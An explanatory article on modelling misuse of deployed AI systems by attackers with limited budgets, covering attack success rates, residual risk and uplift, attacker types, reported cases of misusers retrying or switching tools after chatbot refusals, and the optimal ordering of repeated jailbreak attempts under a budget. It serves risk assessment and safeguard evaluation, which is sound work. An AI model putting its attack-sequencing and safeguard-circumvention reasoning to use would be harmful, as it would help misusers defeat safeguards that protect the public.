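# Modelling misuse of deployed AI systems by attackers with limited budgets

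## What the model has to estimate

Misuse modelling estimates how much harm people will do with a deployed AI system against its developer's wishes. A deployed system is one that members of the public or paying customers can already use, usually through a chat window or a programming interface. Safeguards are any measures the developer takes to make the system harder to misuse, such as training it to refuse harmful requests, filters, identity checks, account bans and repairs. The people who try to get past these safeguards have limited time, money and patience, and the size of this budget strongly affects how much harm follows.

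In an invented case, a man who wants to defraud online shoppers asks a commercial chatbot to write his messages, and it refuses. Over three evenings he tries thirty versions of the request, has an account banned and gets nothing he can use. He then downloads a weaker AI model that has no safeguards and uses it to write the messages. They are clumsier than he wanted, but some shoppers still pay him.

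Each of the thirty tries at getting prohibited help from the system is an attack. The whole project is a misuse attempt, and much of it happens outside the chatbot, since he also has to find victims, open a payment account and move the money. How long a project must last to count as a misuse attempt depends on the harm under study. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) address large-scale harm, so they count only projects on which a novice with less than $30,000 spends more than two weeks.

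A real case followed the same pattern, though the person behind it had a state's resources. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT in mid-October 2025 to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month the user returned and asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, already under way. Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026) reports OpenAI's view that the operators probably used locally hosted Chinese AI models instead. OpenAI inferred part of this account from the user's own reports, which it matched to posts on several platforms. The posts had little effect, and the most popular image that OpenAI found on the art site Pixiv had 108 views.

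That refusal would count as a complete success in a test of safeguards. But the campaign still ran, and its failure to find an audience had nothing to do with the refusal. Other users also switch between tools. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) already noted a growing number of operators who appeared to use several AI models. OpenAI has also described a Russian-language operator whose direct requests were refused and who continued in other ways from several accounts.

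### Why the attack success rate is not a measure of risk

Testers usually report the attack success rate. They run an attack on each of m harmful requests, record S = 1 if the system gives the prohibited answer and S = 0 if it does not, and average the results: (S₁ + … + Sₘ) / m.

A success rate is close to meaningless without the number of tries. If the rate for the fraudster's chatbot is 2% per try and the tries are independent, thirty of them give him a chance of 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%, of succeeding at least once. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes the same effect in a published comparison of two attack methods, which scored 0.89 and 0.31 against the same AI model. The higher figure came from picking the most promising of 392 responses to each request, and the lower one from a single response. The two figures measure different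 things, since a request with a 1% chance per try has a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 tries. When the same researchers put 160 unaltered requests to another AI model up to fifty times each, 83% eventually succeeded, whereas an earlier study had reported 31% for one try. Repetition may not account for the whole gap, because the sampling settings differed, and perhaps the graders did too.

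The rate also counts answers that differ in how much damage they do. Of ten "political activities" requests in that earlier study's test set, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that one would clearly break OpenAI's policy if the system complied, seven were borderline and two were plainly harmless. Grading errors can also distort the measured rate. In their worked example, two systems have the same true rate of 50% and a grader that is right 80% of the time on both, but the measured rates are 60% and 46% because the grader errs in different directions.

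Several measures from 2026 account for the attacker's effort. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) objects that a success counts the same whether it took one query or the entire allowance, and discounts each success by the number of extra steps. The resulting score is convenient, but it combines the chance of success with the effort required, and a risk estimate needs these separately. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) keeps them separate by plotting the share of successful trials against the computing power used. It then reports the amount of computing power at which the share reaches one half, or infinity if it never does. (The paper uses "risk" to mean this share, without reference to harm.) *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) predicts how many tries an attacker needs to reach a chosen success rate. This number can differ greatly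 between attackers with similar single-try success rates.

*Helpful to a Fault* (2026) comes closest to the fraudster's position because it measures the probability that an attacker succeeds before running out of a fixed number of strategies and turns. But all these measures stop when the system gives a prohibited answer. They do not cover whether the answer was useful, how many people were trying, or what the unsuccessful ones did next. In *The PPOu Framework*, Goldstein and Sastry (2024) similarly distinguish between showing that a system can do a harmful thing once and showing that it is a tool worth using, given its reliability, its price and the alternatives. They argue that the likelihood of misuse depends on the actors' skills, resources and intentions as well as on the AI system.

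### Residual risk and uplift

For a given kind of harm, the expected yearly total is

R = N × p × D

where N is the number of misuse attempts in a year, p the chance that one of them succeeds, and D the average harm when one does. Calculated for the system with its safeguards in place, R is the residual risk: the expected harm that remains. Uplift is the difference between R with the AI system available and R without it.

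Suppose that 100 people like the fraudster start each year, and that each successful fraud costs its victims $50,000. A fraud succeeds 30% of the time with the chatbot's full help and 12% of the time with the weaker AI model. Without safeguards, the expected loss is $1.5 million a year. With safeguards, 45% of the fraudsters get the chatbot's help and 55% fall back on the weaker model, so p is 0.45 × 0.30 + 0.55 × 0.12, about 20%, and the residual risk is about $1.0 million. If the chatbot had never existed, everyone would have used the weaker model and the loss would have been $600,000. The uplift of the safeguarded chatbot is therefore about $400,000 a year, and the safeguards prevent about $500,000. These figures leave out the hours that fraudsters spend on the attacks, which they might have spent on the rest of the fraud.

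If the developer halves the single-try success rate to 1%, the chance of getting through in thirty tries drops to 26%, the residual risk to about $830,000 and the uplift to about $230,000. The success rate measured by the test has fallen by half, but the uplift has fallen by somewhat less than half and the residual risk by about a sixth.

The comparison world needs as much care as the real one. If an analyst assumes that without the chatbot the fraudsters would have had no AI at all, and that 5% would then have succeeded, the estimated uplift is about $760,000, nearly double. Goldstein and Sastry describe a 2023 exercise with no comparison world, in which MIT students got a chatbot to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens. It drew policymakers' attention but did not test whether the chatbot did better than a search engine. Follow-up studies that measured uplift gave less clear results.

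Residual risk matters to the shoppers and to anyone planning defences outside the AI system. Uplift is more directly relevant to whether releasing this system makes things worse. The two can move in opposite directions. For example, if somebody publishes a better free AI model, the fraudster's alternative improves, so the chatbot's uplift shrinks while the shoppers lose more money.

Uplift can be easier to estimate than the total when the harm already exists. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) distinguishes estimating a relative change in an established type of attack from choosing absolute values for attackers who become capable only with AI. Analysts can scale past losses up or down for established fraud, but they have no such record for a new pairing of attacker and target and must justify every number from scratch.

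### The parts of the model

The chance p, which the example simply assumed in part, is what a model of the attacker has to produce. It needs seven parts.

| Part | What it specifies | In the fraudster's case |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The harm the person wants to cause | Taking money from online shoppers |
| Budget | The most the person can or will spend, in time, money, accounts or computing power | Ten hours and two accounts |
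| Available attacks | The tries open to the person, each with a cost, a chance of success and a chance of detection | Twenty minutes a try, a 2% chance of success, some risk of a ban |
| Beliefs | What the person thinks those costs and chances are | A guess that one try in ten works |
| Stopping rule | When the person gives up on this system | After thirty failures, when the ten hours run out |
| Fallback options | What the person does after that | A weaker AI model without safeguards |
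| Harm if the attempt succeeds | The damage to other people | $50,000 |

The parts interact, so measuring any one of them alone is not very informative. Suppose a new safeguard stretches each try from twenty minutes to two hours but leaves the attack success rate at 2%. The fraudster now has time for only five tries, and his chance of getting through falls from 45% to just under 10%. Beliefs also affect the number of tries. A man who thinks the chatbot is unbreakable quits after the first refusal, whatever the true rate, while one who expects to succeed one time in ten keeps going for a good while.

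The model has to estimate harm because harm often depends on factors that have little to do with the AI system. OpenAI found that social media posts from a single AI-generated batch could draw tens of thousands of views or almost none, and attributed the difference mainly to the popularity of the accounts that posted them.

### Where the approach comes from

Engineers used trees to model machine failures before anyone used them to model attacks. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013), a survey, traces the use of trees in security to the threat logic trees that Weiss introduced in 1991 and counts more than thirty later approaches. The best known is the attack tree, whose root is the attacker's goal and whose branches are ways of reaching it. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) popularised the method, arguing that "security" means little until one adds "Secure from whom?" and "Secure for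 how long?". In the patent that Schneier filed in 1996, each node can carry a cost, a time or a probability. If any one branch is enough, the attacker's cost is that of the cheapest branch. If the attacker needs all of them, it is their sum. These figures hold only for a particular attacker. O'Reilly's *An Alternative*, a textbook passage on the method, points out that money is a sensible unit for someone who hires help, while time is a better one for a skilled intruder who works alone.

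Attack trees supplied the attacker's goal, options and costs, and the economics of security investment added the defender's decision. Gordon and Loeb (2002) consider a firm that would lose L if someone breached its data, with a current breach probability of v. Spending z lowers that probability to S(z), so the firm should choose z to maximize (v − S(z)) × L − z. The most vulnerable data do not always deserve the most money, since they may cost too much to protect; the Robert H. Smith School of Business (2007), where the two worked, puts the better return at medium vulnerability. The optimal spending is typically below about 37% of the expected loss, although that ceiling depends on the assumed effect of spending on the probability of a breach. The useful part for AI misuse is valuing a safeguard by the loss it prevents. However, the model represents the attacker only as a probability, so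 it leaves out his ability to switch to a cheaper route when the first one gets expensive, as the fraudster did.

AI safety researchers took up the problem in earnest in 2025. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) noted that the safety document for OpenAI's o1 model reported many measurements of biological capability but did not translate them into real-world risk. In the paper's pilot study, cybersecurity experts estimated probabilities from scores on a hacking benchmark. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that red teams, people who attack the safeguards so that the developer can measure them, could establish how hard a dangerous capability was to reach, but conceded that relating this to overall risk needed more research. The same year, Clymer and colleagues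 proposed a way to calculate expected harm from red-team hours. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) took part in that work, and its *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the method as a replacement for disconnected pieces of evidence.

### Worst-case and budgeted reasoning

An older habit in computer security is to assume an attacker without limits, who will find any weakness that exists. For the chatbot, this worst-case reasoning requires knowing only whether some attack works, not how patient attackers are. It can also settle some questions outright. If the AI system with every safeguard removed doesn't help a capable person who wants to do harm, nobody's budget matters. The unlimited attacker is also a reasonable stand-in for a state agency, and a prudent one where a single success would be intolerable. The case for assuming one is stronger still because attacks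 can be shared. A universal jailbreak, which is a reusable attack that works on most harmful requests in a domain, may take months to find, but once it is public, the next person can use it with almost no time or money.

Assuming an unlimited attacker gives nearly every system the same result. Suppose one set of safeguards takes an hour to break and another takes forty. Both fail against an unlimited attacker. But if nine attackers in ten would quit within twenty hours, the second set stops at least nine in ten of them and the first may stop hardly any, and a developer choosing between the two needs to know that. Modelling attackers with limited budgets is the right way to make such comparisons, decide how much a further safeguard is worth, and estimate residual risk. However, it depends on figures for time, money and persistence that come partly from judgement, and an analyst who sets them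 too low may declare a dangerous system safe.

Developers often choose something between the two. Shah and colleagues give their red team extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or looser filters, because a real attacker may put in much more effort than the testers. That is sensible, but Clymer and colleagues warn that overly conservative tests risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies for no gain. A better practice is to make a central estimate first, then raise the budget step by step and note where the decision would change. If it changes only at a budget that no plausible attacker has, uncertainty about budgets matters little to the decision.

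For some harms, the budgeted estimate is close to the worst case, so the choice between them hardly matters. Clymer and colleagues concede that their argument is difficult to make where a handful of answers is enough to cause serious damage, or where the damage comes within days. An attacker who needs so little from the system can get it on almost any budget.

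## Describe the attackers and their budgets

For harms where budgets matter, the analyst has to decide whose budgets to model. A single average attacker represents attackers poorly, because a teenager, a fraud ring and an armed group differ in their goals, skills and budgets, so a safeguard that stops one of them may only delay another.

### Attacker types

Analysts can divide attackers by goal, skill and resources. An attacker's goal largely determines when they stop. Their skill determines how much the AI system helps them, since experts need less help, and their resources determine how many attacks they can attempt.

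Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, list curiosity, ideology, disruption, theft of trade secrets and national security among the motives of computer intruders, but analyse only attacks made for profit. They assume the attacker is a competent cybercrime group with moderate resources and limited money and staff time. They leave out states because they think states already have the resources they need and would gain little from the language models of 2025. That judgement needs revisiting as models improve.

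A first division for a general-purpose chatbot might look like this:

| Type | Goal | Skill | Resources | What is likely to end the project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone fraudster | Money | Low | Spare hours, a few accounts | Hours run out |
| Cybercrime group | Money | High | Staff, cash, bought tools | Expected gain falls below cost |
| Novice with a cause | Large-scale harm | Low in the relevant field | Modest savings, spare time | Patience or money runs out |
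| Armed organisation | Political or military | Mixed, with some specialists | Dedicated staff, many accounts, outside trainers | Loss of trained people |
| State agency | Strategic | High | Close to unlimited | A change of orders |

Dividing attackers into types matters because AI may help some types far more than others. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, sorts potential attackers by training. He estimates that about 20% of 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology could synthesise a dangerous virus, compared with 1% of 20 million science and engineering graduates and 0.1% of 200 million others. He then supposes that an AI system coaches people through laboratory work and planning, raising these shares to 40%, 11% and 1%. By his figures, the number of capable biologists rises from 30,000 to 60,000, while the number of capable people in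 the other two groups rises from 400,000 to about 4.2 million, so a model with only expert attackers would miss nearly all of the increase.

Clymer and colleagues build their example around one type of attacker, the novice, who has little or no experience in the relevant field and stays within the $30,000 limit mentioned earlier. Novices vary in how long they spend on an attempt. Someone who gives up after three days still counts as a novice, but the model leaves out attempts shorter than two weeks because they assume no novice can cause large-scale harm that quickly.

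The definition is easy to apply, but it excludes skilled people, groups and anyone with $40,000. The developer must therefore argue separately that the AI system does not add much to the risk they pose.

### Units of budget

A budget has at least five components, and each needs its own definition:

- **Hours:** all the time the person will put into the project, including work away from the AI system.
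- **Money:** the cash available for tools, materials and hired help.
- **Accounts:** the number the person can open or replace before identity checks stop them.
- **Computing power:** the hardware the person owns or can rent, which matters most for automated attacks and for running a model at home.
- **Tolerance for legal risk:** the highest chance of arrest the person will accept over the whole project.

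Measuring an attacker's budget in a single unit makes the arithmetic much simpler. Carlini and colleagues assume that attackers can exchange time for money, and admit that this is simplistic. The assumption is a fair approximation for a criminal group that hires staff and rents computers at market prices. Computing power is the easiest part of the budget to convert to money because it has a published price.

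If an attacker can replace a banned account, its loss can be counted as hours of the attacker's time. Clymer and colleagues propose an evaluation in which a tester whose account would have been banned keeps working but has hours added to her total. A separate team works out how many hours to add by trying to get around the identity checks, and experts estimate the cost of illegal methods that the testers cannot use.

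Converting an attacker's accounts into hours overstates the risk when he has no way to buy more accounts. Suppose the developer now bans an account after five tries. With two accounts, the fraudster from the earlier example gets only ten of the thirty tries that his ten hours allow. He has an 18% chance of at least one success, and more than six hours left that he cannot use. If he could buy more accounts for half an hour's earnings each, he could make fifteen more tries, and his chance would rise to about 40%.

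Legal risk is the hardest component to convert. Some people will not accept a serious chance of prison at any price, and an attacker who expects to die may not care. Spending other resources can also increase the risk, since a plotter who hires a chemist saves months of study but adds a possible witness. GovAI's *AI and Bomb Plots* notes that police foil a large fraction of bomb plots, and that AI could make plotters harder to detect by reducing their need to contact others. An AI system might therefore let an attacker do more with the same budget, even if it gave him no technical knowledge he could not get elsewhere.

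A workable rule is to convert between two components of a budget only where the attacker can trade one for the other at a fairly steady rate. Otherwise, the model should give each component its own limit and stop the attacker when the first limit is reached.

### The willingness-to-pay distribution

Attackers of the same type differ in how much time they will invest, and the willingness-to-pay distribution describes this variation. Clymer and colleagues get the distribution from surveys of experts on the threat, then combine it with the chance of success for each amount of time spent to estimate annual risk.

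When a harm takes a lot of work, the long tail of this distribution matters more than its average. Suppose 10,000 people start a project that nobody can finish in under 300 hours. The table compares two possible populations, each spending a mean of 60 hours per person. Under the exponential distribution, the number of people still working falls quickly. Under the lognormal one, half the people quit within 20 hours but a few carry on for months.

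| Distribution | People willing to spend over 300 hours | People willing to spend over 600 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, mean 60 hours | About 67 | Fewer than 1 |
| Lognormal, mean 60 hours | About 340 | About 110 |

A safeguard that doubles the time an attack needs, from 300 hours to 600, stops nearly all the capable attackers in the exponential population but only about two thirds of those in the lognormal one. The average doesn't show this difference, because it also depends on whether other attackers quit after 10 hours or 50, and they do equally little harm either way.

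The tail is also the part of the distribution that analysts know least about. Even in the lognormal population, a survey of 100 attackers that every attacker answered honestly would find only three or four who would go past 300 hours. Running the model with several plausible tails is therefore better than fitting one curve to a guess about the typical attacker. For a harm that takes an evening, such as a simple fraud, the tail matters much less and the result depends mostly on the middle of the distribution.

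### When attackers stop

An attacker who wants money should go ahead only if

p × V − C > 0

where p is the chance of success, V the value of success to the attacker and C the cost still to come. Money and hours already spent do not count. The same test applies to each further attack. For the fraudster, the chatbot's help raises the chance of a successful fraud from 12% to 30%. If he keeps the whole $50,000, that help is worth $9,000 to him, and one try with a 2% chance of getting it is worth $180. Twenty minutes of his time, at $30 an hour, cost $10.

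On these figures, he stops after thirty tries because he runs out of time, although another try would still be worth the cost. To make another try unprofitable, the developer would have to cut his chance of success to about 0.1% per try or raise the cost of a try to $180. The value in the calculation is his gain over his next-best option, so a good free alternative makes him give up on the chatbot sooner.

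Carlini and colleagues value an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding and building it. Getting past a safeguard mostly adds to the cost of finding and building the attack, which doesn't grow with the number of victims. Forty hours of work would cost the fraudster $1,200, which is too much for a scheme that brings in $500 but trivial for a group that can reuse the result on a thousand victims. Such safeguards should therefore deter small operators more than large ones.

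Their experiment with half a million emails from the energy company Enron applies the same test to a choice of tools. A conventional scanner processed the collection for $1.50 and found just over 300 passwords. A language model found more than 600, but the cheapest models cost roughly $60 to $100. The extra expense pays off only if a password is worth more than about 40 cents to the thief, assuming that weeding out false positives costs nothing. As models get cheaper, more thefts will pass this test.

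Ideological attackers do not assign a monetary value to success, so expecting to lose money does not make them quit. They stop when they run out of resources or patience, and safeguards work on them mainly by using up one or the other. But they do not want every kind of harm. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) points out that terrorist groups with close local ties depend on local people for recruits, money and legitimacy, and that indiscriminate killing risks losing that support. Klempner (2026), however, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability* that a lack of capability has historically held back mass-casualty attacks more than a lack of motivation has.

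This disagreement affects the forecast because a helpful AI system could lead to many more serious attempts if capability is the main limit, but should change the number little if motivation is. The main limit probably differs by type of attacker, since a group that governs villages has local support to lose and a lone attacker usually has none.

### Evidence on real misusers

The most detailed account of an organised group comes from Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge, who studied AI use by Boko Haram, the jihadist insurgency in north-east Nigeria. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, she conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members. They described specialist units in both main factions that queried AI systems for commanders, trained those commanders and managed paid subscriptions on several platforms. Foreign operatives reportedly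 held one training session for 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters. Dnews' *«Απλώς ρώτα το Grok»*, a Greek news report on the study, cites a former commander who described a unit of 23 people.

These groups are very different from the novice. Exame's *Como grupos terroristas usam o ChatGPT e o Claude* (2026) reports that intermediaries in countries such as Sudan handled subscriptions in supporters' names, and that the group moved to another service if one refused a request or suspended an account. Losing an account would do little harm to such an organisation. Trained and trusted operators may be scarcer, since leaders let only selected people use the tools, according to Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026). Clymer and colleagues assume that each attempt by a novice is independent, but the training conflicts with that assumption,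 because when one trainer teaches forty people, their chances of success rise together.

The study is better evidence of the groups' organisation and persistence than of their results. Premium Times' *Boko Haram used ChatGPT, other AI tools to plan attacks, build bombs*, written after a review of the full report, found that it contained no platform records or forensic data. Juelich cautions that she documents former members' belief that AI made them more effective but cannot establish that it did. ADF Magazine adds that the interviewees were last involved with the groups in 2024, so their accounts of getting past safeguards concern older systems.

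For people acting alone, the evidence is mostly short case descriptions. In *The Terrorism Acts in 2023*, his official report as the UK's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, Hall (2025) expects terrorists to exploit generative AI. Yet Joshua Nair of the news site LADbible reports that Hall knew of only one case in which a chatbot had discussed the planning of an attack, that of Jaswant Singh Chail, who took a crossbow to Windsor Castle in 2021 to kill the Queen. Hall acknowledged that the lack of attacks could mean that people were exaggerating the problem.

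Broekaert and Webber found that documented terrorist plots involving commercial AI tools increased significantly during 2025, according to a summary of their analysis in Small Wars Journal. DW describes a 16-year-old in Finland who used ChatGPT to help write a manifesto before stabbing classmates in May 2025. It also mentions extremists who share the cost of a ChatGPT subscription, which suggests that some have very little money. These cases show that attackers use AI, but the Finnish case does not show that the stabbing depended on it.

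Threat reports from companies cover a wider range of goals. OpenAI's reports from 2025 and 2026, discussed earlier, describe operators who came back after a refusal or spread their work over several accounts. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) collects further examples from the security industry. Forest Blizzard, a hacking group linked to Russia, used language models to learn about satellite capabilities, and the criminal group Indrik Spider used ChatGPT while working inside a victim's cloud systems. But most reports of AI-assisted attacks disclose the final damage and leave out the steps, so Guo and colleagues often could not tell what the AI had contributed. A developer also sees only what happens on its own platform, so a modeller cannot learn from it how many hours or how much money an attacker spends elsewhere.

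### From detected cases to a number of attempts

Known cases are a skewed sample of all attempts. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of being detected. A person who quits after three attempts has a 3% chance of appearing in the records, while one who makes thirty has a 26% chance. Ban records therefore make attackers look more persistent than they are. The records also leave out people who used a model on their own computer from the start.

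Careful attackers bias the known cases in the other direction because they are detected less often. If a developer detects half of clumsy attackers but only 5% of careful ones, and catches 20 clumsy and 5 careful attackers in a year, the true numbers are 40 and 100. Clumsy attackers then make up 80% of the known cases but under 30% of the real population. Dividing each count by its detection rate corrects the bias, but only if the rates are known, and they are hardest to estimate for the attackers who hide best. If AI also makes plotters harder to detect, as GovAI suggests it might, the number of known plots could fall while the true number rises.

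For very rare harms there may be no cases to correct, so the analyst has to start from the population and estimate how many people would attack. Righetti multiplies the size of each group by the share who are able to attack, the share who would escape detection and the share who would try in a given year. He puts the chance that a lone attacker starts an epidemic at 0.15% a year without the AI coach and 1.0% with it. He gives each attack a 20% chance of starting an epidemic, which implies roughly one attack every 130 years without the coach and one every 20 years with it. His 90% range for the chance of an epidemic without the coach is wide, from 0.02% to 1.4% a year. Six subject experts and five experienced forecasters reviewed the work and gave similar central estimates, but they also relied largely on judgement.

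Clymer and colleagues assume a fixed number of attempts a year, whatever the AI system can do. Righetti assumes that easier access tempts more people to try, so he doubles the yearly rate of attempts from 0.03 to 0.06 per million science graduates, and from 0.01 to 0.02 per million people without a science degree. He leaves the rate for biologists at 0.3 per million. Little data supports either assumption. Since expected harm rises in proportion to the number of attempts, modellers who hold that number fixed should also report the result for twice as many.

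## Write a misuse attempt as a sequence of attacks

The chance that a misuse attempt succeeds depends on what the attacker does after each failure, so the analyst has to write the attempt as a sequence of attacks, each of which uses up some of the budget. The theory comes from two older fields. Operations researchers have studied how to order costly tests when one result may make the remaining tests unnecessary, and computer scientists have built planning software for penetration tests, in which hired testers break into a company's network to find its weaknesses.

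Take an attacker who knows three ways of trying to get a prohibited answer out of a chatbot:

| Attack | Cost in hours | Chance of success | Chance per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0.3 | 0.015 |
| B | 60 | 0.5 | 0.008 |
| C | 5 | 0.1 | 0.020 |

The attacker can try each attack only once. The three attacks are independent, so failing with one does not change the others' chances of success. We first assume that a single success gives the attacker everything the project needs from the chatbot.

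### State, actions and stopping

The attacker's state at any moment is everything that affects what can happen next. Here it consists of the hours left (b), the set of attacks not yet tried (U), and the help obtained so far (h), measured by the number of successful attacks. An attacker with 60 hours starts at b = 60, U = {A, B, C} and h = 0.

In each state the attacker can either stop or try any attack in U that takes at most b hours. Attack i uses up cᵢ hours whether or not it works, an assumption that *Cost-damage analysis of attack trees* (2023) also makes. In the new state, b is lower by cᵢ, U no longer contains i, and h is higher by one with probability pᵢ. If the attacker tries C and fails, for example, the new state is b = 55, U = {A, B} and h = 0. The sequence ends when the attacker has enough help, has no attack left that fits within b, or prefers a fallback option.

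Penetration-test planning uses nearly the same description. *Towards Automated Network Mitigation Analysis (extended)* (Speicher, Steinmetz et al., 2017) defines a task by its starting state, its goal, the attacker's budget and the available actions, each with a cost and a probability for every outcome. The attacker tries to maximise the probability of reaching the goal. In one example, an action has a 50% chance of giving the attacker control of a web server, a 49% chance of doing nothing and a 1% chance of crashing the server, which puts it out of reach. An attack on a chatbot can similarly hurt the attacker's chances if it leads to a ban.

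A policy is a rule that names an action for every state. To find the best one, the analyst works backwards from the end. Let V(b, U) be the highest chance of success open to an attacker who has b hours, the untried attacks U and no help yet. If the attacker can afford nothing in U, V is zero. Otherwise

V(b, U) = the largest value, over the affordable attacks i in U, of pᵢ + (1 − pᵢ) × V(b − cᵢ, U without i)

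The attack either works at once, with chance pᵢ, or it fails and the attacker continues as well as possible with what remains.

### Decision trees and Markov decision processes

A decision tree shows every possible history separately. It starts with the first attack and has one branch for each outcome. Each branch either ends or continues with another attack. *Sequential testing problem* (Ünlüyurt, 2025), a review of the mathematics of costly tests, represents a strategy as such a tree. The strategy's expected cost is the sum, over all paths, of each path's cost multiplied by the chance of following it.

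A tree is more than enough for the three attacks. Every success ends the sequence, so an attacker who is still going has seen only failures, and the order can be fixed in advance. "C, then A, then B" describes the whole policy. A tree also works well for a handful of attacks with two or three outcomes each, and a reader can check every path by eye.

However, trees grow quickly, because ten attacks can come in about 3.6 million orders. Many of these orders lead to the same position. If C and A have both failed, the attacker has the same hours and options left whichever came first. A Markov decision process treats the two histories as one state, and ten attacks produce only 1,024 possible sets of untried attacks. *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability* (2025) defines such a process by its states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards, starting state and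 a discount factor for later rewards. For a misuse attempt with a fixed budget, the reward can be 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no discounting.

"Markov" means that the future depends on the current state and not on how the attacker got there. The analyst has to make this true by putting everything relevant into the state. If a second failed try makes the developer watch an account more closely, the state must include the number of failures. *Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers* (Tan, Chin and Ling, 2026) models an intruder who can try the same security control repeatedly, but whose chance of success never rises after a failure, and who is locked out of the control after a set number of failures. The model's state therefore lists the controls within reach and the number of failures so far at each one.

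A Markov decision process saves a great deal of work when different histories often lead to the same position, as with repeated tries or projects that need many successes. When they seldom do, a tree gives the same answer and is easier to explain.

Speicher and colleagues chose Markov decision processes as a compromise between simpler and richer models. Older planning software, which the company Core Security has used commercially since at least 2010, was built on the assumption that the attacker knew the whole network. A richer model also covers what the attacker does not know about the system, but it becomes too large to build or solve for big networks. Markov decision processes still require each attack's chance of success as an input, and *Autonomous Penetration Testing using Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that these chances can vary widely from one system to another. A chance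 of 0.3 measured on one chatbot is therefore weak evidence about the same attack's chance on another.

### The cheapest order

Suppose the attacker has 85 hours, enough for all three attacks, and wants to spend as few of them as possible. In the order C, A, B, the attacker always spends 5 hours on C. A follows only if C fails, which happens 90% of the time, and B follows only if both fail, which happens 63% of the time. The expected spending is

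5 + 0.9 × 20 + 0.63 × 60 = 60.8 hours

and the chance that at least one attack works is 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.685.

No other order has a lower expected cost. To see why, take any order and look at two neighbouring attacks, i followed by j. The attacker reaches them only if everything earlier has failed; call the chance of that Q. The expected hours spent on the pair are

- Q × (cᵢ + (1 − pᵢ) × cⱼ) with i first
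- Q × (cⱼ + (1 − pⱼ) × cᵢ) with j first

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves Q × (pⱼcᵢ − pᵢcⱼ), which is negative exactly when pᵢ/cᵢ is larger than pⱼ/cⱼ. The swap does not affect earlier attacks. It does not affect later ones either, because the attacker reaches them only if both i and j fail, which is equally likely in either order. So whenever an attack with a lower chance per hour comes just before one with a higher chance per hour, swapping them lowers the expected time. The order with the lowest expected time has no such swaps left, so it runs from the highest chance per hour to the lowest.

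Ünlüyurt traces this rule to a 1972 paper by Butterworth on finding faults in machines. *A Comparison of Decision Analysis and Expert Rules for Sequential Diagnosis* (Kalagnanam and Henrion, 2013) uses the same swapping argument for a machine with exactly one faulty part. It cites Simon and Kadane (1975) for a similar rule when the chances are independent, as they are here.

People do not always follow the rule, even in work they know well. Kalagnanam and Henrion asked experienced motorcycle mechanics how they would order their checks for the possible causes of five faults. For one carburettor problem, a mechanic's own order would have taken 50 minutes on average, compared with 32 under the rule. Across all the faults, the rule saved an average of 14%, and it still saved time when the estimated checking times and probabilities were wrong by a factor of up to about 2.5. One mechanic accepted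 the new order after an explanation, but another rejected it because he preferred to follow the chain of causes through the engine.

Attackers may be just as inflexible about the order of their attacks, but for an attacker with 85 hours, a poor order only adds time. The worst order, B then A then C, takes 71.75 hours on average, 18% longer than the best, and the chance of success is 0.685 in every order. A modeller who only needs the success rate of well-resourced attackers can therefore ignore the order.

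An attacker can also use this ratio to decide which attacks are worth making. *Pandora Box Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* (2022) describes a problem Weitzman studied in 1979, in which a searcher pays to open boxes with uncertain contents. Weitzman showed that the searcher should give each box an index based on its cost and possible contents, and open the boxes from highest index to lowest. For an attack that yields a prize worth v with chance p, the index is v − c/p. If the chatbot's help is worth 100 hours of work to the attacker, the indices are 50 for C, about 33 for A and −20 for B. The order is the same as before, but B is not worth trying because its index is negative.

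### A hard budget

The average is 60.8 hours, but the time needed varies widely. An attacker following C, A, B finishes after 5 hours 10% of the time and after 25 hours 27% of the time, but needs the full 85 hours the other 63% of the time. A hard budget limits the maximum, so someone with 61 hours can't carry out the full plan, even though it takes less than that on average. *Quantitative analysis of attack-fault trees via Markov decision processes* (2024) accordingly calculates a strategy's maximum cost separately from its expected cost.

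With 60 hours, the ordering rule can fail. An attacker who follows it tries C and then A, has 35 hours left, and cannot afford B. The chance of success is 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.37. Spending all 60 hours on B would have given 0.50. The backward calculation finds this by comparing the three possible first moves:

- **A first:** 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37, since only C is affordable afterwards.
- **B first:** 0.5, since no hours are left.
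- **C first:** 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37, since only A is affordable afterwards.

The same calculation for other budgets gives:

| Budget in hours | Best set of attacks | Best chance of success | Chance under the ordering rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | C | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 20 | A | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 25 | A and C | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 60 | B | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 65 | B and C | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| 80 | A and B | 0.65 | 0.37 |
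| 85 | A, B and C | 0.685 | 0.685 |

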